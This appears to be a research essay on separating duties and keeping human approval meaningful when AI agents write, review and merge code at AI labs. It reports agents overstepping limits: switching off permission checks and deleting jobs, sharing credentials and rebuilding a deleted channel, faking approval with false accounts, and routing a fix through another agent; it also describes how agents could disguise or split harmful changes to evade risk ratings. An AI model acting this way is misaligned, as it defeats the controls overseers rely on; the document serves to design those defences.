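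GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that a user's approval of a pull request they asked Copilot to make does not count towards the required number of approvals. Farrag and Saber report that GitHub's stated reason is to preserve the control that required approvals are supposed to provide. The rule has an effect only where a codebase requires approvals and the platform can tell that an agent did the work. GitHub could not have applied it at Bashi AI, where agents used people's accounts.

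The highest level of SLSA's *Source*, part of an open specification for protecting software from tampering, requires two "trusted persons", defined as humans, to agree to each change. If an agent uploads the change, two people must review it, and the person who requested it could be one of them. The specification lets organisations exempt a "trusted robot", such as a tool that updates software packages, provided that no one can influence its identity or code alone. A coding agent arguably doesn't meet the intent of that condition, because one person's request can determine what it writes.

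The best objection to requiring a second person is the time and effort they need to learn what the requester already knows. This is a reason for the requester to review the work first, without having that approval counted. In remarks reported by the technology publisher O'Reilly, Wu similarly said that without clear ownership, junior engineers produce many pull requests and senior engineers are overwhelmed by AI-generated code, unsure how thoroughly anyone has tested it.

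### What Anthropic has published about its own process

Clinton's account, published in August 2026, describes the most detailed arrangement of this kind that a frontier lab has made public. Before anyone writes code, Claude reads the project's design document, compares it with a catalogue of known attack techniques and with the company's past decisions, and rates the security risk. Once the security team trusted these ratings, it let teams approve their own projects if Claude rated the launch's risk low enough.

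When someone opens a pull request, several agents review it automatically, each with one narrow focus, alongside conventional scanning tools. The agents must write a proof that each finding is valid. The share of pull requests that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%, and Anthropic estimates that its current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That estimate covers only bugs that caused an incident, so it is weak evidence about errors nobody has noticed.

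Anthropic divides its code by risk. It reserves human review for regulated or critical code, and some entire codebases strictly require human approval. Elsewhere, Claude can review and merge changes. The company logs every approval with the signals and reasoning behind it, and people review a sample weighted towards riskier changes. A new automated reviewer starts in what Clinton calls shadow mode, posting comments for human approval until the company trusts it. The security team also tests reviewers by trying to insert malicious changes.

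The Claude Code team told Willison that code owners, the named people responsible for particular parts of the codebase, manually review all changes to the core of the product. The system prompt, the standing instructions that the product gives to the model, also has an owner who must approve changes. A growing share of changes to the product's outer layers gets only automated review. The team took more than six months to reach this point, and removed the human reviewer from particular files once the automated reviewer seemed to catch every issue in them. After an incident, the team adds the pull request responsible to the tests for future versions of the automated reviewer. Both the decision to remove a human reviewer and the tests depend on issues that people or incidents have already revealed.

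This arrangement leaves several duties combined:

- On lower-risk code, Claude proposes, approves and executes. Different agents hold the duties, and Clinton argues that narrowly focused reviewers do not share biases and blind spots. Separate instructions should make some of their errors different, but not those that come from shared training. (A later section examines how accurate automated reviewers are.)
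- Teams both propose and approve projects that Claude rates as low-risk. The rating determines whether anyone else looks, so it is itself a form of approval.
- The automated reviewer supplies the recorded reasons for its own approvals. The log goes to a separate security system, but a reviewer that misunderstood a change would also describe it wrongly there.

The sampling, the trial period and the planted changes are compensating controls. Clinton gives neither the sampling rate nor the share of planted changes that reviewers caught, so outsiders cannot tell how well these controls work. If people checked 1% of automated approvals at random, any one bad change would have a 99% chance of escaping review. Weighting the sample by risk improves the chance of catching a bad change only if the change looks risky. Clinton also does not say whether a requester may give the final approval, or whether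 changes to agents' permissions and to monitoring always need a person's approval.

Anthropic's guidance for customers is stricter. It warns that separation of duties "holds only if branch protection requires a person's approval", and recommends giving every part of the codebase a human owner whose credentials agents cannot use. By that standard, the outer layers of Claude Code have compensating controls but not segregation of duties.

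### Companies that let AI approve changes

GitHub has made approval by an AI reviewer widely available. Administrators can let its automated reviewer's approval count towards the number of approvals a pull request needs, and can limit this to certain files, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The setting is off by default.

Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* covers the codebase behind the web-hosting company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards, which receives more than 400 pull requests a week. When every pull request needed human approval, people approved more than half without a comment. Vercel then had an AI model rate the risk of each one. A person must still approve high-risk changes, such as those to authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure, and any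 change that touches 100 or more files or a file with a designated owner. An agent approves the low-risk changes.

Vercel first generated the ratings without showing them to engineers, then showed them, and only then used them to decide who approved changes. It had planned to stop if the share of changes that engineers later reverted exceeded three times the normal 1.7%. Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review, and two of the 513 that people reviewed anyway. The average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9 hours.

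Human review of high-risk changes also seemed to improve. Reviewers raised security concerns on 27.2% of them, up from 6.3%. They may have had more time, or the warning that Vercel's agent posted on those changes may have prompted them. The share of high-risk changes that they rubber-stamped fell only from 12.4% to 11.9%, which suggests that extra time was not the whole explanation. One change caused an incident during the experiment, and it was one that the model had rated high-risk and a person had approved.

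Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that the customer-service software company approves more than 19% of its pull requests with no human reviewer. Separate agents check different aspects of each change, including its description, logic and safety, and the system refuses large changes. In a pilot of just over 100 changes, engineers reverted none. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, 497 changes reached production with no human reviewer. The engineer who ships a change remains accountable for it and has to watch it in production.

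Over nine months, Intercom's downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while the number of deployments doubled. However, the company also changed much else about how it worked during that time, and AI approved only a minority of the code changes. Intercom also reports that engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its server code, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. This compares who wrote the changes, not who approved them, and people may have kept the harder work. Intercom also observes that humans had approved every product change that caused a past outage, but this is even weaker evidence because humans used to approve every change.

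Results elsewhere are less favourable. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that as AI wrote more of the software company's code, merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74, and incidents rose roughly in proportion.

### What these figures cannot show about rare failures

In Vercel's comparison, engineers chose which low-risk changes to send for review, rather than assigning them at random, and they probably chose the ones they were less sure about. There were also only two reverts, and chance alone would put both in the reviewed group almost one time in five.

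The sample is also too small to detect a rare disaster. Suppose one low-risk change in 10,000 were catastrophic. The chance of seeing none in 671 would be more than 90%, yet Vercel, which automatically approves roughly 12,000 changes a year, should expect about one catastrophe a year. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, Vercel would need about 30,000 changes without a catastrophe, which would take around two and a half years.

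A lab that merges tens of thousands of changes a day could reach that number quickly, but only failures that somebody notices would count. Users complain about a broken web page within hours, but a subtle flaw in training data might not show until the lab has trained and tested the model. Even then, engineers may never trace it to the change that caused it. A low revert rate for changes to training data could therefore mean that nobody has found the errors.

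Finally, ordinary mistakes are a poor guide to deliberate sabotage. Vercel's model rated 92% of security changes as high-risk. Some of the other 8% may have been harmless, but an agent trying to get a harmful change approved would try to make it resemble them. Vercel tests its model against three kinds of hidden instruction, and argues that a successful attack would at worst get one low-risk change approved automatically. That understates the problem, because the attack would aim to make a dangerous change look low-risk. Intercom's refusal to approve large changes has a similar weakness, because an agent could split one harmful change into several small ones that each look harmless.

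### Should a person approve every change?

One argument for universal human approval is that any system for choosing which changes need approval can choose wrongly. If a person has to approve everything, nobody can avoid scrutiny by disguising a dangerous change as a trivial one. SLSA (2025) called two-party review its strongest control against many kinds of source code tampering, but acknowledged that the requirement was controversial and hard for small projects to meet. Having to approve every change also makes people keep learning how the code works. O'Reilly quotes Wu as saying that Anthropic's engineers had to understand every line an agent wrote, at least for the time being, to prevent unknown vulnerabilities and respond quickly to incidents.

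The best reply is that people cannot do this at the volume agents now produce. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company merged about 2,500 changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day as of September. The higher figure seems to be a peak, since Willison's (2026) post on the piece describes a chart showing about 17,000 a day in early September and 30,401 on the 9th. At five minutes each, 17,000 changes would occupy about 180 people for a full working day, and 30,000 would occupy more than 300. If the lab did not supply those people, its approvers would end up like GMAC's signers. People are also losing their understanding of the code. *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the Claude Code team was saying that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase.

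Requiring approval only for some actions saves human approvers' limited attention for those where an error would matter most. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends letting a coding agent read code and run tests freely but requiring approval before it triggers a deployment. Vercel's experience supports this approach, since large high-risk changes there now wait nine hours for a first review, down from 24.7.

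The strongest objection to selective approval is that an attacker would gain most by manipulating the risk rating, and could hide harmful changes among those rated low-risk. A lab can reduce this danger without requiring human approval for every change. People rather than a model should decide which parts of the codebase always need a human approver. The lab can then use a model's risk rating to require human approval elsewhere, but never to remove it. People should also check a random sample of changes rated low-risk, because checks chosen only by rating would miss risky changes that were rated too low.

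A frontier lab probably makes too many changes for people to approve each one, so some will have to go ahead without human approval. The published results support this for web pages and documentation, where errors show quickly and a revert undoes most of the damage. They offer little support for exempting training code, and none for exempting permissions or monitoring.

A lab could also require human approval before each large training run rather than at each merge. Agents would merge changes into an experimental copy of the training code, and a person would approve the combined version. This would require far fewer approvals, because a lab merges changes far more often than it starts large runs, but the approver would have to review all the changes at once. When Bashi AI's agents combined eight pull requests into one, an engineer approved the resulting 1,325-line change, but Manji could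 not tell from the record whether the engineer had read it as closely as the separate pull requests.

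## Enforcing the separation through identities, permissions and one-time approvals

An approval rule separates duties only if the agent cannot break it. An agent instructed to ask before merging can still merge, so the rule depends on the agent noticing, understanding and following it. If the agent's account has no permission to merge, the codebase blocks the attempt even if the agent misses, misunderstands or ignores the rule.

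In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, published in September 2026, the independent researcher Qishuai Jing tested how effective written instructions are on their own. Jing told three models from different developers to get explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had each model rule on 150 proposed actions five times. The models let through 78.1% of the openly dangerous actions. This figure overstates the failure, because Jing counted a request for approval as if the agent had then approved the action itself, even though a model that stopped to ask had followed its instructions. The models' inconsistency is harder to excuse, since their rulings on the same action matched only 49% to 71% of the time, even with randomness set as low as possible.

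Instructions can also lead an agent to remove a real control. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's document, describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions caused the agent to start helper agents with their permission checks switched off, and one helper deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic discovered this only when it noticed the jobs were missing. It believes the helper meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Because the agent could switch the checks off, they restrained it no better than an instruction would have. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass.

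### One identity for each agent and purpose

Software can refuse an action only if it can identify who is attempting it. Each agent therefore needs its own account, and an agent that does two jobs needs two. Clinton recommends a "single-purpose identity with the minimum permissions" for every agent. A general-purpose account tends to accumulate permissions. It might need to read logs this month, restart a service the next and merge an urgent fix after that, until it can both propose and execute changes even though nobody decided that it should.

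Agents must not share credentials with people or with each other. At Bashi AI, where agents worked through engineers' accounts, nobody could later tell from the record which approvals a person had given. GitHub's coding agent now leaves better evidence. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), the agent cryptographically signs every commit, or saved change, which confirms that the agent made it and that nobody has altered it since. The signature does not identify who requested the work, so a lab has to record that separately.

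Separate accounts also fail to keep agents apart if the agents can share credentials. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports OpenAI researchers' account of agents involved in a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. For weeks, the agents had used an internal store of software packages as a message board, where they shared credentials and assignments. OpenAI revoked the credentials and deleted the board, but the agents rebuilt it by another method and resumed working together.

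One way to prevent agents from leaking credentials is to give the credentials only to an intermediary. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, survey systems that do this. The agent requests an operation, and the intermediary checks the request and performs it.

The designer can then give each account permissions that exclude the incompatible duty. A basic set for a lab might look like this:

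| Account | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Edit its own copy of the code and open pull requests | Approve, merge, launch jobs or edit the approval rules |
| Automated reviewer | Comment, and approve the kinds of change that people have assigned to it | Edit the code or choose which changes it may approve |
| Job launcher | Start approved versions | Edit code or approve anything |
| Logging service | Add entries | Change or delete entries |

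This is static separation, which is often impractical among people because a small team cannot hire a second engineer for every duty. A lab can create another agent account at almost no cost, but doing so separates only the permissions and does not make the model's judgement more independent.

Permissions also have to be as narrow as the decision behind them. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to one recipient, but the system gives the agent a general permission to send mail. The mail service would then correctly accept a message to somebody else. A lab makes the same mistake if a researcher approves one evaluation and the agent receives a key that can launch any job. Zhou and Zhang express the requirement formally, and in simplified form it is:

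effects the credentials allow ⊆ effects the approved policy permits

Everything the credentials make possible must be something that somebody approved. Checking that a credential is genuine does not establish this.

### What an agent can reach through other agents

When an alert goes off at Anthropic, a Claude agent reads the production logs, looks for the cause, writes a report and sometimes writes code to fix the bug. According to Clinton, the agent's account can only write new documents, post in company channels and read production logs, so it cannot deploy a fix.

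After a model upgrade, the incident-response agent asked another Claude instance, which could write code, to push a fix. It sent the request over the company's Slack, and the human review gate stopped the attempt.

Each of the three permissions was reasonable, and nothing in Clinton's description suggests that the upgrade changed them. An auditor who looked only at the agent's own account would probably have found nothing wrong. The new model had used its permission to post messages in a new way. Clinton's boundary around access and actions therefore includes an agent's access to other agents, and does not rely on the model's instructions or on beliefs about what the model can do.

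A designer can apply this by working out each agent's reach:

reach = the agent's own permissions + the permissions of every agent that will act on its requests

The calculation continues through any agents that those agents can ask in turn, and stops wherever an independent person must approve. The response agent did not have permission to change code, but its reach included writing code and trying to push it through the second instance. Its reach did not include deploying the code, because a person had to approve that. The human review worked because it applied to the fix, whichever agent submitted it. If Anthropic had required approval only for actions by the response agent's account, the request to the second instance would have bypassed the review.

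Stopping agents from communicating would also have prevented the incident, but Clinton writes that agents now routinely message each other on Slack. He recommends that they use the same channels as people, which at least lets staff see the requests. To prevent such a request from succeeding, a lab also has to control what authority the request carries.

Some of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey use digital permits that an agent can narrow but not widen when it passes them on. If the response agent delegated a task with such a permit, the second agent could not use the permit to deploy anything. The permit does not help if the second agent acts on the message with its own, broader permissions, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. The deployment system therefore needs to trace each request to its origin, and should reject it unless every agent in the chain had permission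 to make it. A message about a bug can inform the second agent's work without giving it permission to release the fix.

Limits on individual agents can also add up to more than anyone approved. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item, which delegates the purchase to two others. Each of them may buy one item, so together they can buy two. The same could happen in a lab with a single approved training run. The remedy is a shared count from which each agent reserves its share before acting. The system has to check the count and make the reservation in one indivisible step, or two agents could both claim the last run.

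Retries cause a similar problem. If a launch request times out, the job may have started anyway. Ordinary software can attach the same identifier to each attempt so that the launcher can detect repeats. But an agent may rewrite the request or split it in two, and the launcher will treat the result as a new request. Until someone finds out what happened to the first request, the lab should count the approved run as used. Withdrawing the agent's permission would block another attempt but would not stop a job that had already started.

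### Two accounts are not two actors

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a cyber security challenge 122 times across seven models. It had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer, who decided what the project would accept, refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

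These numbers are weak evidence of how often agents would do this in ordinary work. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, most of them in a single sustained effort. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. AISI also can't be certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

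Still, someone designing an approval rule needs to know only that such behaviour is possible. According to ai.rud.is, the agent used a second account under its control to make its change look approved. A project that merged any change with two supporting accounts would have let the agent approve its own work. The opposite problem also arose in AISI's test, where later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The number of accounts can therefore be higher or lower than the number of actors using them.

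A lab can control who opens an account, which an open-source project usually cannot. It should tie each approver's account to one employee and bar agents from creating accounts or adding names to the list of approvers. It should also require the approver to touch a physical security key for each sensitive approval. If the key is needed only at login, an agent working on that employee's computer may be able to approve changes for the rest of the session. The touch confirms that a person was present, but they may still have approved the change without reading it.

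AISI observed that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier. Counting only approvals from known employees would provide such a barrier against approval by false accounts, but an agent could still use those accounts to post comments that influence a real approver.

### Whose approval counts on GitHub and under SLSA

When someone asks GitHub's Copilot agent for a pull request, GitHub does not count that person's approval of it. Its current documentation says that "Another reviewer must approve the pull request before it can be merged." But the other reviewer does not have to be a person. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent. Since September, administrators have been able to count Copilot's approval towards the required number of approvals, and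 GitHub's announcement mentions no exception for changes that Copilot wrote.

If an administrator allowed Copilot to both write and approve changes in a codebase that requires one approval, a single employee might be able to ask Copilot to write a change and have Copilot approve it. A lab should leave Copilot approval off wherever its own rules require a person's approval.

SLSA's two-party review allows no such combination, because both reviewers must be human. The two rules otherwise have a similar effect:

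| | GitHub, for Copilot's pull requests | SLSA, for a change uploaded by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requester's approval | Does not count | Can be one of the two |
| AI reviewer's approval | Counts if an administrator allows it | Does not count |
| Other people needed | One, if the codebase requires one approval; possibly none if Copilot's counts | At least one |
| Edits after approval | Cancel Copilot's approval | Need review as well |

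SLSA also limits an approval to one context, such as one branch (a line of development) of a codebase. Moving reviewed code elsewhere generally requires another review. A lab could use this rule to stop an approval for an experimental branch from carrying over to the code that trains its next model. SLSA requires continuous enforcement, so a lapse restarts the period for which an organisation can claim the control. The ten seconds at Bashi AI when a script had set the number of required approvals to zero would have counted as a lapse.

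Both rules apply to merging, but agents' code often runs earlier, when automated workflows test it. Those workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets that the agent lacks. By default, a person must therefore approve each workflow run after Copilot changes the code, and GitHub advises checking for edits to the workflow files first. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting that lets administrators remove this step, because waiting for a person slows testing. Without the step, the agent can both propose code and cause it to run with greater permissions than its own. A lab that wants faster tests should run them in a sandbox that contains no secrets.

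### Two employees for access to model weights

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists ten notable security controls, one of which requires a second employee to approve requests for access to model weights and other sensitive resources. This makes it harder for a thief with one employee's credentials to gain access. The August edition still lists the control, according to ai.rud.is.

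The second employee approves access rather than each use of it, so someone who has been let in can do whatever that access permits until it ends. To limit the damage, Anthropic restricts how fast data can leave sensitive systems, which would make copying several terabytes of weights slower and easier to notice. Staff with privileged cloud accounts must also log in again every hour, so a stolen session is useful for less time. The published description does not state that the second employee must approve again at each login.

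Anthropic says that its protections are not designed to stop "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The two-person control governs these people's requests, so it protects better against stolen credentials than against two colleagues working together. Outsiders cannot judge the control's exceptions, because Anthropic redacted part of the description in February, and ai.rud.is reports that the August edition withholds caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying those controls.

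Neither account explains whether an agent can request access. If it can, the person who gave the agent its task should not be the second employee.

### Approvals that cover exact content and work once

Correct identities and permissions still leave a gap between approval and execution. Suppose an agent prepares a script that trains a small model on less strictly filtered text:

1. **Approve.** A researcher reads the script and approves job 512.
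2. **Alter.** The agent replaces the script, perhaps to fix a bug it has just noticed or perhaps to do something the researcher would have refused.
3. **Execute.** The launcher looks up job 512, finds a valid approval and runs the new script.

The approval is genuine and the launcher followed its rule, but nobody approved the code that ran.

A lab can close this gap with a cryptographic hash, a short value that software computes from a file's contents. Any edit to the file changes the value, and with a modern hash nobody can feasibly construct a different file that matches. The approval system stores the hash of what the researcher read. Just before starting the job, the launcher computes the hash again and applies this rule:

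run only if hash(files about to run) = hash(files approved), and nobody has used the approval before

The launcher has to do this itself, with code the agent cannot change. Jing's first version checked only the description of the action, so an agent could obtain approval and then swap the file. In a live test, two of seven such attempts deleted a decoy file. None of the seven ran after Jing fixed the flaw. In a larger set of 31 attempts to tamper with or misuse an approval, also checking the file just before execution raised the number blocked from 19 to 28.

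Approvals also need to expire after one use, because running identical code twice can have different effects. A script that deletes the oldest saved copy of a model will delete a different copy the second time. Jing found that an earlier version of the system blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval. Making each approval single-use raised this to 100%.

The launcher should mark the approval as used before it starts the job. If it waited until the end, a crash could leave the approval available for another run. A crash will sometimes waste an approval this way, but that is less harmful than allowing one to be reused. An approval request that nobody answers should expire too. Jing's system treats silence as refusal after a fixed time.

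A hash protects only the material that goes into it. If the approved script loads "the latest" training data, somebody can change the data without changing the script. The approval therefore has to cover the code, the settings, and the versions of the data and any other software that the job uses.

This strictness causes problems in research, where people often run an experiment, adjust it and run it again. If every adjustment needed another approval, researchers would soon approve without looking. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing approvals within explicit limits. A researcher could approve up to 20 runs of the same code, with one setting allowed to vary between two stated values, and the launcher would check the range and count the runs. That seems reasonable for small experiments inside a sandbox. Large training runs and changes to permissions or monitoring are rarer and riskier, so each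 should need an exact, one-time approval.

### How well the combined controls worked

Jing combined these mechanisms in a system with four roles. A planner drafts an action, a gate applies fixed rules to allow it, refuse it or refer it to a person, an executor runs only what has passed, and an auditor reviews the record. Jing tested versions of the system on 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 attempts to get around the rules, 31 attempts to misuse an approval and 32 faults, such as a missing rules file.

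The main result concerns the attempts to get around the rules. Five of the 122 could not have run on any system, which left 117:

| Controls | Harmful actions that got through |
|---|---|
| None | 115 (98.3%) |
| Rules applied to each command | 51 (43.6%) |
| Full approval system | 36 (30.8%) |
| Full approval system, file check and sandbox | 9 (7.7%) |

The file check made no difference here because these attempts did not involve altering an approved file. The sandbox therefore accounts for the whole of the last step, stopping 27 of the 36 harmful actions that the approval system had let through. A lab that built the approval system without the sandbox would have let through four times as many harmful actions. The sandbox's contribution may be larger, since this count excludes any actions it could have stopped but that the other controls had already blocked. In a separate comparison on 88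 actions, removing the sandbox allowed 45 that it had previously stopped.

The 7.7% figure is uncertain because Jing calculated it from a model of how the sandbox would behave. When Jing ran a subset of the attempts against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6%) took effect. The two rates almost match, but the model had predicted that a different set of actions would succeed, so the match is partly luck. The sample is also so small that the true rate could be anywhere from 4% to 14%.

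The controls also wrongly refused 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks (11.1%). The gate's rules had allowed all six, but the sandbox blocked them because its list of permitted locations was narrower. A lab could avoid some of these refusals by making the gate's rules and the sandbox's list match. This could also help security, since people whose legitimate work keeps failing will be tempted to run agents with the checks switched off.

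Jing tested one system on one computer, and assumed that the agent could not alter the gate, its rules or the record. Jing also treated every request for human approval as granted, and did not let agents work together. The 7.7% could therefore be too high for a lab whose approvers would refuse some of those requests, and too low for one whose agents can ask each other for help, as Anthropic's did.

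## Keeping human approval from becoming a formality

Jing counted every request for human approval as granted, which is close to how people behave. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the permission prompts it shows them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. An approver is rubber-stamping only if they would have approved whatever the screen showed. The test is therefore how often approvers stop the rare request they should refuse.

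### Why approvers stop looking

Harmful changes are rare, and people often miss rare things. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that the miss rate in an artificial baggage-screening task rose fourfold when they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts. Experts are affected too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found that mammographers missed 30% of cancers in the clinical setting, where cancer was rare, but only 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common, according to *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

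People miss the rarest targets most often. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to drifting attention. Reading code differs from scanning a picture, so these rates do not carry over directly, but drifting attention is a likely cause of misses in both.

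Repeated prompts make approval more of a formality. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical guards for the same coding agent, one that asks for approval five times and one that asks hundreds of times. After three hundred harmless requests, the person is likely to approve a malicious one by habit, so the guard that asks more often protects less. The prompts may also give people little to examine. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

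*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that software practitioners may also keep approving requests because they are tired or trying to meet a deadline, rather than because they are growing more confident in the agent.

Approvers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it. This bias causes people to follow bad advice and overlook problems that the computer did not flag. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (*Augmentation or erosion?*), 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced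 ones. According to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, high workload, complex tasks and short deadlines make automation bias more likely, and various methods can reduce it but none reliably removes it.

An agent's pull request usually comes with the agent's own explanation of the change. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that a reviewer who reads this explanation before or alongside the code will tend to confirm what the agent meant to do instead of judging what the code does. They expect this to affect careful reviewers as well as hurried ones. This is a well-reasoned hypothesis, but they worked from labs' public documents and did not observe any reviewers. Medical research on explanations is mixed. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found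 that explanations led users to think for longer when they disagreed with a model, but it also cites evidence that explanations can make people less likely to notice a serious error.

### The 1,053-tester study

Anthropic measured the problem directly before it made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code in August 2026. In auto mode, an AI classifier decides which commands to allow or block, replacing most permission prompts. To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers used Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

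The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also published the number of commands that only one of them stopped, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

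Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with people approving by habit, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The table shows how little an inattentive approver adds. The classifier alone would have stopped 89.0% of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If the tester could also stop commands, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is one extra catch for every 176 dangerous commands. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, people would have to answer about 176,000 prompts for each extra catch.

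The testers' misses also overlapped with the classifier's. If the two had been unrelated, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they refused six. The commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

Letting a person overrule the classifier may do more harm than good. The testers approved 800 of the commands that the classifier blocked. If their approval had released those commands, the combined system would have stopped only 137, or 13%. This estimate is pessimistic, because a real warning would make some people more careful, but it shows that a lab should make it easier for an approver to add a refusal than to cancel one. Only someone other than the requester should be able to release a blocked action.

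### Limits of the study

The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it broke. People protecting their own project might look more carefully, although they might also be more rushed. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the study does not show how people or the classifier would handle a subtle flaw. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make the classifier the default.

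A permission prompt also differs from a code review. The prompt interrupts someone who is trying to finish a task and shows them a single command, while a code reviewer has set time aside to examine a whole change. The 13.6% figure therefore applies to people who supervise an agent as it works, and isn't a reliable estimate of the catch rate of a second researcher reading a pull request.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Actions the user had not explicitly asked for caused serious harm in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks, experience or caution.

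The study also does not support removing people from the most sensitive decisions. Willison noted that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have passed the classifier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. It had earlier conceded in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

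### Would a better approval step catch more?

The study's results can also be read as reflecting bad prompts, with little bearing on human judgement. Anthropic's usage data support this reading. Users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% does not measure dangers caught. It does show that the same people will push back when asked about what the agent should do.

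Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested the design of the prompt itself. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, but hidden instructions in a document cause the agent to put raw invoice data in the attachment. The final request names an approved recipient and an ordinary file, so nothing in it looks wrong. The researchers randomised nothing about the agent and instead varied what 80 volunteers saw before deciding, with 20 people using each design:

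| What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

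Better information more than halved the rate of harmful approvals. Rearranging the same facts may also have helped, but the data are consistent with no improvement. Half of the requests were harmful, and research on rare targets suggests that the volunteers would have missed more in ordinary work, where harmful requests are rarer. Even under these favourable conditions, volunteers using the best design approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests.

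Reducing the number of prompts does not help by itself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through 18 actions, seven of which exceeded the user's request. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. People who set rules in advance saw only about 11 prompts each, but their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower. They had mostly chosen "ask me" as their rule, and when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions it should not have taken. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment does not contradict Anthropic's finding about long sessions. The experiment also does not explain why people who had set their own rules approved more of the bad requests they saw than people who decided on every action.

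People caught far more in these two experiments than in Anthropic's, but they also saw far more bad requests and had no other work to do. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic tasks with a compromised agent, and only 8.6% noticed the attack. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from better design and how much from knowing that there is something to find.

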